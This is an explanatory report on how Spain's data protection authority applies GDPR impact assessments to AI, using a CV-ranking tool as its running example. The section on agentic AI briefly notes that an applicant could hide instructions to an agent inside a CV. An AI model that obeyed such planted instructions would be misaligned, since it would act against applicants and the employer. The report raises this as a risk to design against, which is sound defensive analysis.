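# How Spain's data protection authority applies impact assessments to AI

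## The duty to assess high-risk processing and the AEPD's 2019 list

The Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD) is Spain's data protection authority. It supervises how companies and public bodies comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's personal data law, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA, or EIPD in Spanish) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms ("high-risk processing"). In a DPIA, the organisation works out what could go wrong for the people affected and what it will do about it.

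The GDPR has no separate DPIA for artificial intelligence. An AI system that works on personal data goes through the same test as a customer database or a network of cameras, and in Spain the usual starting point is a list of eleven criteria that the AEPD published in 2019. (The EU's AI Act, a later law, adds an assessment of its own for some systems.)

The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. An employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants by their CVs is the controller because it chose the purpose, filling a vacancy, and the means. It therefore answers for the assessment, even though another company wrote the software. According to BOE (2021), Spain's official gazette, the AEPD's role under the GDPR is to supervise, and its tasks do not include advising controllers or resolving their queries. Controllers, with their data protection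 officers, lawyers or consultants, must identify their own processing and evaluate its risks.

### What Article 35 requires

"Processing" covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it. Article 35(1) requires the controller to carry out a DPIA before processing starts if the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing make a high risk to people likely. The article gives particular attention to new technologies, but it sets no numerical threshold and names no technique.

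Article 35(3) then gives three cases in which a DPIA is always due:

- a systematic and extensive evaluation of people's personal aspects by automated means, profiling included, on which someone bases decisions that have legal effects for those people or affect them in a similarly serious way;
- large-scale processing of special categories of data (health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and the other sensitive kinds in Article 9) or of data on criminal convictions and offences;
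- systematic, large-scale monitoring of a place open to the public.

The CV tool may well belong to the first case, if the employer chooses whom to interview based on the ranking. But the three cases are only examples, and much other processing can also meet the general test of Article 35(1). A controller often couldn't tell from the article alone whether it must carry out a DPIA. Article 35(4) therefore requires every national authority to publish a list of the kinds of processing that need one. Article 35(5) also allows authorities to publish a list of processing that is exempt.

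### The eleven criteria

The AEPD published its compulsory list on 6 May 2019, in a three-page document entitled *Listas de tipos de tratamientos de datos que requieren evaluación de impacto*. Most of its entries describe features that processing may have, rather than whole activities such as "credit scoring" or "recruitment". In plain words, they are:

1. Profiling or rating people, including collecting data from several areas of their lives (performance at work, personality, behaviour) that cover various sides of their personality or their habits.
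2. Making automated decisions, or contributing heavily to them. This includes any decision that stops a person from exercising a right, obtaining a good or service, or being party to a contract.
3. Observing, monitoring, supervising, geolocating or controlling people systematically and exhaustively. This extends to collecting data and metadata through networks, apps or public places, and to processing the unique identifiers that single out users of websites, interactive television or mobile apps.
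4. Using special categories of data, data on criminal convictions or offences, data that show a person's financial situation or solvency, or data from which one can deduce sensitive information.
5. Using biometric data, such as fingerprints or facial features, to identify a person uniquely.
6. Using genetic data for any purpose.
7. Using data on a large scale. For the meaning of "large scale" the AEPD refers to WP243, a set of European guidelines on data protection officers.
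8. Combining or linking database records from two or more processing operations that have different purposes or different controllers.
9. Processing data about vulnerable people or people at risk of social exclusion: children under 14, older people with some degree of disability, disabled people, users of social services, and victims of gender-based violence, along with their descendants and people in their care.
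10. Using new technologies, or using established ones in an innovative way (at a new scale, for a new objective, or in combination with others), so that new forms of collecting and using data arise, with risk to people's rights and freedoms.
11. Processing data in a way that prevents people from exercising their rights, using a service or performing a contract. The AEPD's example is a controller that received the data from another controller and relies on an exception to the duty to inform the people concerned.

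A controller will need a DPIA "in most cases" where the processing meets two or more of the criteria, unless the processing appears on the list of exempt operations. The more criteria the processing meets, the greater the risk and the more certain the need for a DPIA.

Meeting two criteria creates a strong presumption of high risk, but the words "in most cases" allow exceptions. A controller may still conclude that such processing is not high-risk, though it should be ready to show the AEPD why. In its June 2021 guide, the AEPD interprets the rule more strictly. Some summaries also make the rule sound stricter. Sainz de Vicuña Lapetra and Muñoz Díaz-Regañón (2019), in *List of data processing operations for which a data protection impact assessment*, give the rule correctly but introduce the entries as operations that "will always be considered" likely to create a risk, although the word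 "always" does not appear in the list.

Most of the list's content is European in origin. The AEPD says the list builds on and complements WP248, the guidelines on impact assessments from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced in 2018. WP248 has nine criteria, as SCL's *When to Conduct DPIAs?* notes, and is also the source of the two-criteria rule. However, WP248 adds that a controller may in some cases decide that a single criterion is enough to call for a DPIA. The AEPD left that sentence out, but it labelled its list non-exhaustive, which has much the same effect, because meeting only one criterion, or none, does not show that a controller's processing is safe.

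### The list does not name artificial intelligence

The AEPD's list does not include artificial intelligence among the things that trigger a DPIA, although descriptions of the list often say it does. The terms "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "machine learning" do not appear in the document.

The confusion probably comes from criterion 10, which is easily oversimplified. Sainz de Vicuña Lapetra and Muñoz Díaz-Regañón, for instance, shorten it to "the use of new technologies", which is easily read as "AI". The full text is narrower, because the technology or its use must involve new forms of collecting and using data that carry a risk to people. Replacing a spam filter with a more advanced one would be unlikely to meet that test. The criterion also sets no date after which a technology stops being new, so two controllers could reasonably disagree about whether a type of software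 that was novel in 2019 still qualifies.

This matters less in practice than it might seem, because the other criteria depend on what happens to people and their data, whatever the technique. The employer's CV tool rates applicants (criterion 1) and may contribute heavily to a decision about who gets a contract (criterion 2). Both criteria would apply whether the tool was a large language model or a spreadsheet with a scoring formula. Using AI is also not enough by itself to require a DPIA, since a system that inspects welds on a production line and handles no personal data falls outside the GDPR.

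### Legal standing and the European review

The AEPD calls the list *orientativa*, meaning indicative, and the binding rule is Article 35(1). The EDPB's *Opinion 6/2019 on the draft list of the competent supervisory authority* (2019) treats every national list as a further specification of Article 35(1), which prevails in any case, and concludes that no list can be exhaustive. A controller therefore cannot justify a missing DPIA on the ground that its kind of processing is not on the AEPD's list.

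The Board reviewed the Spanish draft because it was not limited to people in Spain. When a national list concerns goods or services offered in several member states, the monitoring of people's behaviour there, or the free movement of data, Article 35(6) requires the national authority to use the consistency mechanism, in which the Board reviews the draft before adoption. Twenty-eight other authorities had already received their opinions between September 2018 and January 2019. The Board wanted the lists to share a common core but otherwise left the authorities some discretion for national circumstances.

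The Board's opinion of 12 March 2019 asked the AEPD to add two entries missing from its draft list, one for biometric data used to identify people and one for genetic data. Each was to count only in conjunction with at least one other criterion. The Board warned that without these changes the list might lead to inconsistent application of the duty. It did not comment on the remaining entries, which by its own account meant that it wanted no further action on them. A lawyer's note from the time, Garralon's *The Spanish Data Protection Agency has published a list of processing operations*, calls the opinion "favorable", though "conditional" would be more accurate. The published list includes both additions as criteria 5 and 6, which brings the total to eleven with the nine from WP248.

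The additions overlap with criterion 4, which covers the special categories of data in Article 9, because those categories already include genetic data and biometric data used for identification. Counted literally, a laboratory that stores genetic samples meets two criteria, 4 and 6, through a single feature. Yet the Board had said that processing genetic data is not necessarily high-risk on its own. The AEPD's document has no rule against counting the same feature twice. It is probably best read as requiring the second criterion to reflect something further about the processing, such as its scale or the vulnerability of the people involved.

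The national lists still differed after the review. Sainz de Vicuña Lapetra and Muñoz Díaz-Regañón found the Spanish list very similar to the French, English, German and Italian ones. But Bulgaria added the migration of data from one system to another, and Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal added scientific and historical research. Each of these additions counts only alongside other criteria. A company that runs the same recruitment tool in several countries therefore has to check more than one list.

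### The proposal for a single European list

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that would amend a large body of EU digital law, including the GDPR. It would replace the national lists with one EU list of processing that needs a DPIA and another of processing that does not. It would also introduce a common template and methodology for DPIAs.

Member state governments, acting through the Council of the EU, accepted the idea but disagreed about who should make the final decision. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June 2026, shows the two versions side by side.

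| | GDPR today | Commission proposal | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing that needs a DPIA | Each national authority publishes a list | EDPB proposes one EU list, Commission reviews and adopts it | EDPB draws up and publishes one EU list |
| Exempt processing | Optional national lists | Compulsory EU list, by the same route | Compulsory EU list from the EDPB |
| Template and methodology | No common EU version required | EDPB proposes, Commission reviews and adopts | EDPB publishes both; Commission may also adopt the template |
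| Existing national lists | In force | Valid until the Commission adopts the EU lists | Valid until the EDPB publishes the EU lists |

Under its own version, the Commission could alter the lists drafted by the data protection authorities. The Council's draft leaves the lists to the authorities, acting together as the Board. Both versions give the Board nine months from the date the regulation starts to apply, and both require a review at least every three years, which the AEPD's 2019 list has never been subject to.

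Under the change, the AEPD would no longer keep a list, and the Board would have no national lists to review. A recital in the Council's draft adds that national guidance should not contradict the Board's and that authorities should update or repeal their own where necessary, which could affect the AEPD's 2021 guide. Article 35(1) and the three cases of Article 35(3) would stay as they are. The employer with the CV tool would still have to carry out a DPIA for high-risk processing, but it would look up the criteria in a different document. Neither version specifies what the EU list would contain or whether it would mention AI.

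The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, support this part of the package. They adopted a joint opinion on 10 February 2026, and their press release places the common templates and lists under the heading "Steps in the right direction" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). MediaLaws' *The EDPB and the EDPS issue a second joint opinion* (2026) also counts the DPIA amendments among those the two bodies welcomed for the sake of harmonisation.

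Their main objection was to another Commission proposal, under which information would not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, explains the concern that an organisation could split its work among separate legal entities so that none of them could identify anyone alone, and so escape the GDPR, including the duty to carry out an impact assessment. That would have weakened the duty more than any change to the lists. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council has since rejected the new definition.

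The digital rights network EDRi (2026) accepts that harmonisation can be a legitimate aim, but fears that wider exemptions and heavier reliance on "whitelists" of exempt processing could weaken preventive safeguards, and that risk assessment could shift too far towards controllers' internal procedures. The concern is reasonable because the exempt list would become compulsory, but how serious it is depends on what the Board would put on that list, which nobody yet knows.

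The Board began work on the template without waiting for the legislation. It published a draft on 14 April 2026, with set fields for the main elements of Article 35, and took comments until 9 June (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*).

The legislation has stalled. In March 2026 the EU's heads of state and government called for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of the year. The Council settled its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026), but White notes that negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament on the GDPR and electronic privacy alone. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December that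 Parliament had paused its negotiations after divisions within the EPP, its largest political group. Article 35 therefore remains unamended in December 2026, and controllers in Spain still work from the eleven criteria of 2019.

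## Deciding whether an AI system needs an assessment, and scoring its risk

On the 2019 list, the employer's CV tool meets criterion 1 (rating people). It will normally also meet criterion 2 (contributing heavily to decisions), since a recruiter with 400 applications and a ranked list is unlikely to read all 400. Criterion 10 (new technology) is harder to judge. An employer could argue that CV-sorting software is no longer new, but that argument would be weaker for a language model that infers applicants' temperament from their writing. The employer doesn't have to settle this, because a DPIA is probably necessary under the first two criteria alone. Other criteria may also apply, such as criterion 4 if the tool can deduce an illness or trade union membership from a CV.

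The AEPD dealt with almost exactly this case in September 2026. In a press statement, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis* (2026), it said it had sent a warning to a company that was considering an AI tool to analyse CVs, score them and possibly prioritise candidates for new hires and internal moves. The company had told its staff about the tool but had not yet started using it. According to the AEPD, the tool could directly influence decisions about access to employment and promotion, which comes close to the wording of criterion 2. The AEPD said the company must carry out a DPIA beforehand if the processing could entail a high risk. This leaves the company to judge the risk, as the AEPD did not say that ranking CVs always requires a DPIA.

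The company had told the AEPD that a person would make the final decision. As the legal news site El Derecho reports in *La AEPD recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en análisis de CV* (2026), the AEPD answered that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach their own decision, without automatically adopting the tool's result. Such involvement can take the tool outside the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions, but criterion 2 still applies because it also covers systems that only contribute to a decision.

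### When the AEPD considers a DPIA mandatory

The 2019 list is only one of several routes to DPIA. The AEPD's *Gestión del riesgo y evaluación de impacto en tratamientos de datos personales* (2021), its 160-page guide to risk management, contains a table of mandatory cases. The table repeats the general test of Article 35(1) and adds eight situations in which the controller must carry out a DPIA:

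- the processing falls under one of the three cases in Article 35(3);
- a special law requires a DPIA for it;
- it matches one of the examples in WP248 of processing that needs a DPIA;
- it meets at least two of the WP248 criteria;
- it meets two or more criteria on the AEPD's 2019 list;
- the controller has found a high risk after considering the situations in Article 28(2) of Spain's data protection act, which include possible discrimination and the profiling of people's performance at work;
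- EDPB guidelines identify it as processing that needs a DPIA;
- a code of conduct or certification scheme that applies to it requires one.

The fifth entry leaves out the words "in most cases" and so turns the 2019 presumption into an obligation. The guide can't change the law, but a controller that relied on an exception would now be contradicting the published view of its supervisory authority. An exception would be hard to justify for the CV tool, since it probably falls under several of the entries at once.

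The guide also lists cases in which a controller does not need to carry out a DPIA. One is processing that is unlikely to create a high risk. Of the other exceptions, the most useful for a recruiter covers processing similar to what has already been assessed. An employer that has carried out a DPIA for its CV tool can rely on the results for the next vacancy, as long as the nature, scope, context and purposes remain very similar. It would need to look again if it began to use the tool for promotions, because the purpose and the people affected would be different. Two narrower exceptions cover processing that a law regulates in detail, if a DPIA was carried out during the legislative process, and processing that the authority checked before May 2018 and that has not changed since.

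### The list of exempt processing

A controller can also check whether its processing appears in the AEPD's *Indicative list of the types of data processing that do not require* a DPIA, which has seven entries. They cover:

1. processing that follows guidelines or authorisations from supervisory bodies and has not changed since;
2. processing under an approved code of conduct that already includes a full DPIA;
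3. processing necessary for a legal duty or a public task, if a full DPIA already exists and the law does not demand another;
4. the work of self-employed professionals such as doctors and lawyers, unless it meets two or more of the 2019 criteria to a significant degree;
5. internal staff administration in small and medium-sized companies, where the law requires the processing;
6. the running of owners' associations in apartment buildings;
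7. the management of members' and donors' data by professional colleges and non-profit associations, sensitive data excluded.

The fifth entry covers human resources management in small companies, but only where the law requires the processing. The draft was broader. In its *Opinion 12/2019 on the draft list of the competent supervisory authority* (2019), the EDPB objected that human resources, accounting and social security data in general could include processing likely to create a high risk, and asked the AEPD to restrict the entry to operations that are mandatory by law. No law obliges an employer to rank applicants with software, and applicants are not yet staff, so the CV tool falls outside the exemption for both reasons. The restriction to mandatory operations also excludes most AI systems that a small company might buy to manage its employees.

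Processing that is exempt from a DPIA must still comply with the GDPR. The EDPB pointed out that controllers must assess the risks this processing poses to people to choose suitable security measures. Every controller therefore needs a way to estimate risk, even when no DPIA is required.

### How the AEPD rates individual risks

The GDPR distinguishes only between high risk and everything else. The AEPD considers two levels too coarse for managing risk in practice, partly because they make it hard to see how far safeguards have reduced it. It proposes four levels, which depend on how probable a harm is and how serious its impact would be:

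| Probability | Very limited impact | Limited impact | Significant impact | Very significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| High | Low | High | Very high | Very high |
| Low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Improbable | Low | Low | Medium | Very high |

Impact depends largely on whether people can recover from the harm. Discrimination, or interference with a constitutional right, is "very significant" if it is irreversible and "significant" if it is reversible. Probability depends on past incidents. One known case at any organisation in the past year makes a risk's probability "high", and several make it "very high". One case in ten years makes it "low", and a risk with no known case is "improbable". These criteria don't adjust for how many organisations use the technology, so a widely used, closely watched type of software will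 tend to score worse than an obscure one with the same failure rate.

In the last column of the matrix, the risk is very high whatever the probability. If the employer concludes that its CV tool could discriminate against applicants in a way that can't be undone, the risk is very high even if no such incident has ever occurred. If the employer thinks it could correct the harm, for example by reconsidering rejected applicants before filling the post, it would also have to estimate the harm's probability.

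The controller doesn't need the matrix for most risk factors, because the AEPD has already assigned a minimum level to more than a hundred of them. It drew these factors from the GDPR, Spanish law and European guidelines. The following factors matter most for AI systems in the workplace. The last column gives the number each level adds to the total score.

| Risk factor | Level | Value |
|---|---|---|
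| Vulnerable people, including those in an unequal position towards the controller | Very high | 0.9 |
| Profiling | High | 0.7 |
| Evaluating or scoring people | High | 0.7 |
| Predicting or inferring new personal data | High | 0.7 |
| Automated decisions without human intervention | High | 0.7 |
| New technologies (immature or emerging) | High | 0.7 |
| Automated processing to support decisions | Medium | 0.5 |
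| "Intelligent system" | Medium | 0.5 |
| Employees | Low | 0.2 |

The AEPD does not assign a risk level to artificial intelligence itself. AI appears as a separate factor only in a later list of further possible factors, next to blockchain and neural interfaces, where the AEPD left the columns for impact and probability blank. The same list includes bias in decision-making, algorithmic discrimination, and rates of false positives and false negatives. Among the factors that do have a level, AI is mentioned only as an example. Some systems that keep learning remotely illustrate a lack of transparency about who is involved in the processing, which the AEPD rates as a medium risk. Leaving the level for AI open makes sense because a model's risk depends on its use. But a controller could easily count one model three times, as an intelligent system, as a new technology and as artificial intelligence.

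Some of the levels are also hard to reconcile. The AEPD counts employees as a low risk factor and people in an unequal position towards the controller as a very high one, yet employees are plainly in an unequal position towards their employer. It does not explain which level should prevail. A job applicant arguably has even less power than an employee, and if the employer with the CV tool accepts that applicants are in an unequal position, this factor alone makes the risk very high.

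### The formula and the recruitment tool

To combine the factors, the AEPD suggests a simple formula. Two scores *a* and *b* give a total of

*a* + *b* − *ab*

and the controller then combines this total with the third score in the same way, and so on. For any number of factors, the result equals 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − score). A total below 0.4 is low, from 0.4 to below 0.6 medium, from 0.6 to below 0.9 high, and from 0.9 very high.

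The same formula gives the chance that at least one of several independent events will happen. This explains why the order of the factors makes no difference, why each new factor raises the total, and why the total never reaches 1. However, the AEPD's values are numbers attached to four labels, not probabilities, and the factors are rarely independent. The AEPD writes that factors can reinforce each other, even exponentially, and it offers an analysis of their dependencies as a more demanding alternative.

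The inherent risk of the CV tool, meaning its risk before any safeguards, works out as follows:

- Profiling and evaluation are both high: 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.91.
- Decision support is medium and raises the total to 0.955.
- New technology, if the employer accepts that it applies, is high and raises the total to 0.9865.

The tool reaches the top band after two factors, and its risk is still high if the employer counts profiling and evaluation as one factor. The two could be seen as the same feature, since the AEPD's examples of profiling include classifying individuals and its examples of evaluation include scoring them. If they are counted once, profiling and decision support give 0.85, and new technology brings the total to 0.955.

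The score is much less informative about how the employer uses the tool. Suppose recruiters accept the ranking without question, so that the tool in effect makes automated decisions without human intervention. Replacing decision support (0.5) with that factor (0.7) raises the total after three factors from 0.955 to 0.973. In its September 2026 warning, the AEPD treated genuine human judgement as a central issue, yet here its absence adds less than 0.02 to the score and leaves the tool in the same band. Once a few serious factors are present, further differences in risk can change the total only slightly, so a careful design scores almost the same as a careless one.

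### A milder system

Conversely, the formula can overrate the risk of systems that do little harm. For example, an assistant might read requests from staff ("my laptop won't connect to the printer") and send each one to the right IT technician. It doesn't rate anyone or decide what anyone may have. Two factors clearly apply, because the people are employees (low) and the software is an intelligent system (medium). The total is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6, which is the threshold for "high". The example and its score are this report's, not the AEPD's.

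The AEPD's tables list web services and automated processing as medium risk factors. If staff send their requests through a web page and the assistant forwards them automatically, counting both factors raises the total to 0.9, or "very high", the same band as the CV tool. An ordinary web form for staff, with no AI behind it, also scores 0.6, so AI is not the cause of the high totals. In general, processing stays below the threshold for a high total only if its sole risk factor is a medium one, or if it has no more than four factors and all are low.

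By contrast, the assistant probably meets at most one criterion on the 2019 list, criterion 10. WP248 is slightly stricter because it counts employees as vulnerable people. A cautious controller could therefore count two criteria, vulnerable people and innovative technology, which would bring the assistant under the AEPD's table of mandatory cases. Even so, it would be hard to show that routing printer problems is likely to create a high risk to anyone's rights.

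The AEPD's answer to this kind of objection is that nobody has to use its method. It calls the method indicative, recommends that organisations extend their existing risk methodology to cover data protection, and requires any alternative to be at least as effective at identifying and analysing the risk factors. The controller must also document and justify its analysis. This is a fair defence of the guide as guidance, but it helps a large company with a risk department more than a small one that turned to the guide because it had no method.

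The alternatives also have drawbacks. García-Sotoca Barreda, a data protection manager at the Spanish state-owned group Tragsa, compares several of them in *Derecho de protección de datos personales y análisis del riesgo* (2025). The methods of the Catalan and French data protection authorities cover only DPIAs, so they are designed for processing that a controller has already found to be high-risk. General standards such as ISO 31000 can be used to decide whether processing is high-risk, but they apply to every kind of risk and leave the organisation to work out what counts as harm to people's rights.

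García-Sotoca Barreda describes the AEPD's 2021 method as consistent, simple and an improvement on its 2018 guides, which mixed harm to people with breaches of the law and even with the organisation's own financial losses. His main reservation is that the AEPD wants companies to integrate data protection into their general risk management but doesn't explain what to do when the company's interests conflict with those of the people affected. He discusses the four levels and the combination of probability and impact, but not the formula, so his approval doesn't address the problem of the IT assistant.

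### The AEPD's software

The AEPD has built its risk factors into two free programs. Administración Electrónica (2021), the Spanish government's portal for digital administration, announced the first, Evalúa-Riesgo RGPD, in July 2021. It helps controllers identify risk factors, makes a first estimate of inherent risk and indicates whether they need a DPIA. The second version of Evalúa-Riesgo dates from September 2022, according to the AEPD's *Innovation and Technology* page.

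The second program, Gestiona RGPD, includes the functions of that version and adds a register of up to 500 processing activities. According to the AEPD's *Gestiona RGPD/Manage GDPR* page, the program runs entirely in the user's browser and sends no data to the authority. The AEPD (2024) released a new version in May 2024 that expanded the catalogue of suggested privacy measures from just over 500 to almost 800, and it still offered Evalúa-Riesgo as a separate tool at that time.

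The controller must still make the decision, whichever program it uses. The AEPD states that using Gestiona does not amount to managing risk or carrying out a DPIA, and its *Evalúa-Riesgo RGPD* page describes the score as a minimum that the controller must adjust where necessary. "Minimum" suggests that the controller should normally adjust the score upwards, which is little help to the controller of the IT assistant.

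The way Gestiona presents its results is more helpful. According to the AEPD's *Manual usuario Gestiona RGPD* (2024), a high score produces a message that a DPIA is recommended, while processing that meets one of the listed conditions produces a message that a DPIA is mandatory. The CV tool would be told that a DPIA is mandatory. For the IT assistant, a DPIA would only be recommended, unless its controller had also selected one of the listed conditions.

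This distinction is hard to reconcile with the GDPR if "high" means the same thing in the software and the regulation, because Article 35(1) requires a DPIA for all high-risk processing and never makes it merely advisable. García-Sotoca Barreda reads the 2021 guide in the same strict way, so that a high or very high level leads to the extra steps of a DPIA. The software makes more sense if a high score is only a warning that the processing may be high-risk in the legal sense.

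The AEPD's examples support that reading. Its manual lists video surveillance and recruitment among the common activities of small companies that it considers low-risk, and for which Gestiona supplies a help document. But the AEPD's 2021 tables treat video surveillance as a high risk factor, which is enough by itself for a total of 0.7. For recruitment, an employer that reads CVs in the ordinary way can start from the help document, but it needs to go back to the mandatory cases if it adds a tool that scores applicants.

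The controller of the IT assistant can reasonably treat its score of 0.6 as a reason to look more closely, and may then conclude that the processing isn't high-risk, provided it records why. The AEPD repeats WP248's advice that a controller who is still unsure should carry out a DPIA anyway.

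## Carrying out the assessment, and how assessments fail

The employer with the CV tool can assign the DPIA to its own staff or a consultant, but it remains responsible for the result. According to the AEPD's 2021 guide, an employer that has a data protection officer must seek the officer's advice and document both that advice and its own decisions. Any company that processes the CVs on the employer's behalf must help with the assessment and provide the necessary information.

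The GDPR requires only that the DPIA come before the processing, so an employer could buy the tool, connect it to its recruitment system and begin the DPIA shortly before launch. The AEPD strongly recommends starting before the design stage. A late DPIA may show that the employer has wasted its money, and the GDPR requires controllers to build safeguards into the design, which is hard to do if they study the risks afterwards. An organisation that has already paid for a system also has an incentive to find it necessary, though the AEPD doesn't give this reason.

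### Describing the processing

The controller begins by stating the purpose, which the AEPD wants to be specific, measurable and achievable. "Modernising recruitment" is too vague to test. "Choosing 20 people to interview from 400 applicants within a week" is better, because someone can check whether the tool achieves it and whether another method would also achieve it.

The controller then divides the processing into phases, follows the data through their life cycle and lists the systems and other assets involved. The AEPD illustrates this with recruitment, in a diagram that marks the operations in each phase and shades the phases that use no personal data. For the CV tool, the diagram would shade writing the job advertisement, but not receiving the CVs, scoring them, showing recruiters the ranking or deleting the files. An employer that does this carefully may discover, for example, that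 the supplier keeps copies of the CVs.

### Suitability, necessity and proportionality

Article 35(7) requires the DPIA to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The AEPD divides this into three tests, which it takes from the Spanish Constitutional Court's case law on restrictions of fundamental rights.

In the suitability test, the controller shows that the processing works by setting a threshold of effectiveness, such as a 5% margin of error or detection of 95% of cases, and giving evidence that the processing reaches it. The employer might require the tool to shortlist 95% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would have chosen in past vacancies. However, this threshold measures agreement with the recruiters, so a tool that copied their choices would pass even if they favoured men.

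For the necessity test, the controller considers whether the purpose is important enough to justify high-risk processing, whether each operation contributes to it, and whether a less intrusive method would work at least as well. The alternative might use different data, affect fewer people or need only a small change to an existing process. A form with five questions about the job's essential requirements might reduce 400 applicants to 60 without scoring them. If the form worked as well as the tool, the employer would have to use it.

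Much depends on what counts as equally effective. The AEPD returned to this point on 3 December 2026 in a new guide on biometric access control, which it says updates its analysis of necessity (AEPD, 2026). According to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), the existence of a card or code doesn't by itself make a biometric system unnecessary, but the controller must check and document whether a less intrusive alternative would be equally effective. By the same reasoning, people's ability to read CVs would not rule out the CV tool, but the employer would have to explain why human review isn't good enough.

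To assess proportionality in the strict sense, the controller sets out the effects on people's rights, the measures that reduce them and the evidence of benefits, and then decides whether the benefits justify the harm. The AEPD counts benefits to the people concerned and to society, and regards a DPIA that relies only on business interests as incomplete. This makes the employer's case harder, because its main benefit is saving its recruiters' time. It could argue that applicants would get faster and more consistent decisions, but it would need evidence for both.

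If the processing fails any of the tests, the controller must change or abandon it. The AEPD advises against continuing with the DPIA in that case, or even consulting the authority, because no safeguard can make up for unnecessary processing.

### What AI adds

The AEPD's February 2020 guide on AI and the GDPR applies the necessity test to the choice of technology. The controller should consider whether another kind of solution could achieve acceptable results with less risk. A technology's novelty doesn't justify its use. In January 2021, the AEPD published audit requirements for processing that includes AI. Auditors can choose from a catalogue of controls on matters such as training data quality, bias, accuracy and human supervision.

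Besides the CV tool's overall accuracy, the employer needs to know how often it rejects good applicants, whether it does so more often for some groups, and whether recruiters can and do overrule it. The supplier holds much of this information, so the employer should ask which data the supplier used for training, how it tested for bias, what it does with the CVs and how it will announce changes to the model. The GDPR requires a supplier that processes the CVs on the employer's behalf to help with the DPIA. A supplier that sells software to run on the employer's own servers, and never handles the CVs, has no such duty, so the employer should require this information and help in the contract.

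The AEPD's *Política general para el uso de IA generativa en procesos administrativos* (2025) shows how much depends on control over the system. It contains tables from December 2025 in which the AEPD rates threats from its own use of generative AI. The AEPD compares external services such as ChatGPT, other companies' models that run on infrastructure it controls, and systems built or adapted to its own specifications. A few of its ratings are:

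| Threat | External service | Model on controlled infrastructure | Custom system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but false answers | High | Medium | Low |
| Bias in the training data | High | Medium | Low |
| Leaks or misuse of personal data | Very high | Low | Very low |
| Difficulty in deleting personal data | Very high | Medium | Low |
| Reproducing social inequalities | High | Medium | Medium |
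| Uncritical use by staff | High | High | High |

The AEPD says the ratings estimate exposure, not probability or impact. It recommends external services only for tasks without personal data, which would rule out an employer pasting CVs into a public chatbot. Moving the tool to the employer's own servers wouldn't solve every problem, since the last row is rated high for every system. The AEPD isn't entirely consistent here, because it rates "excessive trust" by users separately and lowers that rating from high to low as control increases. It lists a first triage of DPIAs among its own uses, and requires human control if decisions are involved.

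AI agents use language models to pursue a goal and can act with some independence. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the AEPD notes that one agent can serve several kinds of processing with different implications for data protection, so a controller can't assess the agent once and reuse the result for all of them. Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, adds that the controller must design and document the data flows, and that the roles of the controller and the supplier need specific analysis when an agent uses outside services.

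The agentic guide also has a "rule of 2", which warns against combining uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action, according to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*. If the CV tool became an agent that read applications, had access to health information and sent out rejections, it would combine all three. An applicant could hide instructions to the agent in a CV. The simplest solution would be for a recruiter to send the rejections.

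### Safeguards and the remaining risk

The AEPD has the controller score the processing again after choosing safeguards. For each risk factor, the controller judges how effective the safeguards are. If their effect is negligible or limited, the factor keeps its level. If the effect is significant, the controller estimates a new level, and if it is "maximum", the factor falls to low. The controller then recalculates the total from the new levels. The AEPD suggests that a low or medium residual risk can be acceptable, while anything higher calls for more safeguards and another calculation.

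Suppose the employer's tool is an established product, so that new technology doesn't count as a factor. The other three factors give an inherent score of 0.955. The employer might choose the following safeguards, with illustrative ratings of their effect:

| Risk factor | Before | Safeguard | Effect | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling | High (0.7) | The tool compares stated qualifications with the job's requirements and infers nothing about personality | Maximum | Low (0.2) |
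| Evaluating or scoring people | High (0.7) | The employer tests for errors and differences between groups, and corrects them | Significant | Medium (0.5) |
| Decision support | Medium (0.5) | A recruiter reads every CV before rejecting anyone | Significant | Low (0.2) |

The new total is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.68, which is still high. If the employer rated the effect of its bias tests as "maximum", scoring would also fall to low and the total would be 0.488, or medium. Whether the remaining risk appears acceptable therefore depends on a single judgement about the quality of the tests. If new technology did count and stayed at high, the total would be about 0.85 even with the "maximum" rating.

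The third safeguard also weakens the case for having the tool, because a recruiter who reads all 400 CVs saves little time. The employer would then need to return to the necessity test, and the AEPD expects controllers to go through the process more than once.

### The views of applicants

Article 35(9) requires the controller to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, "where appropriate". The AEPD expects the controller to tell them that the processing is high-risk, explain the possible harm and ask for less intrusive alternatives. A satisfaction survey that mentions only the benefits isn't enough. Yet the AEPD also says the consultation should make people aware that they are running these risks for a greater good, which comes close to assuming that the processing is justified.

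The employer doesn't know who its future applicants will be. It could ask trade unions or recent applicants, preferably including some it rejected, since those it hired have less reason to complain about the selection.

### Prior consultation

If the risk remains high and the controller can't reduce it by reasonable means, Article 36 requires it to consult the AEPD before processing starts. The score of 0.68 doesn't determine whether the employer must consult, but the employer would need good reasons to call the remaining risk acceptable. WP248's examples of unacceptable residual risk include serious consequences that people may not recover from, such as dismissal, and losing a job offer because of a faulty score is fairly similar.

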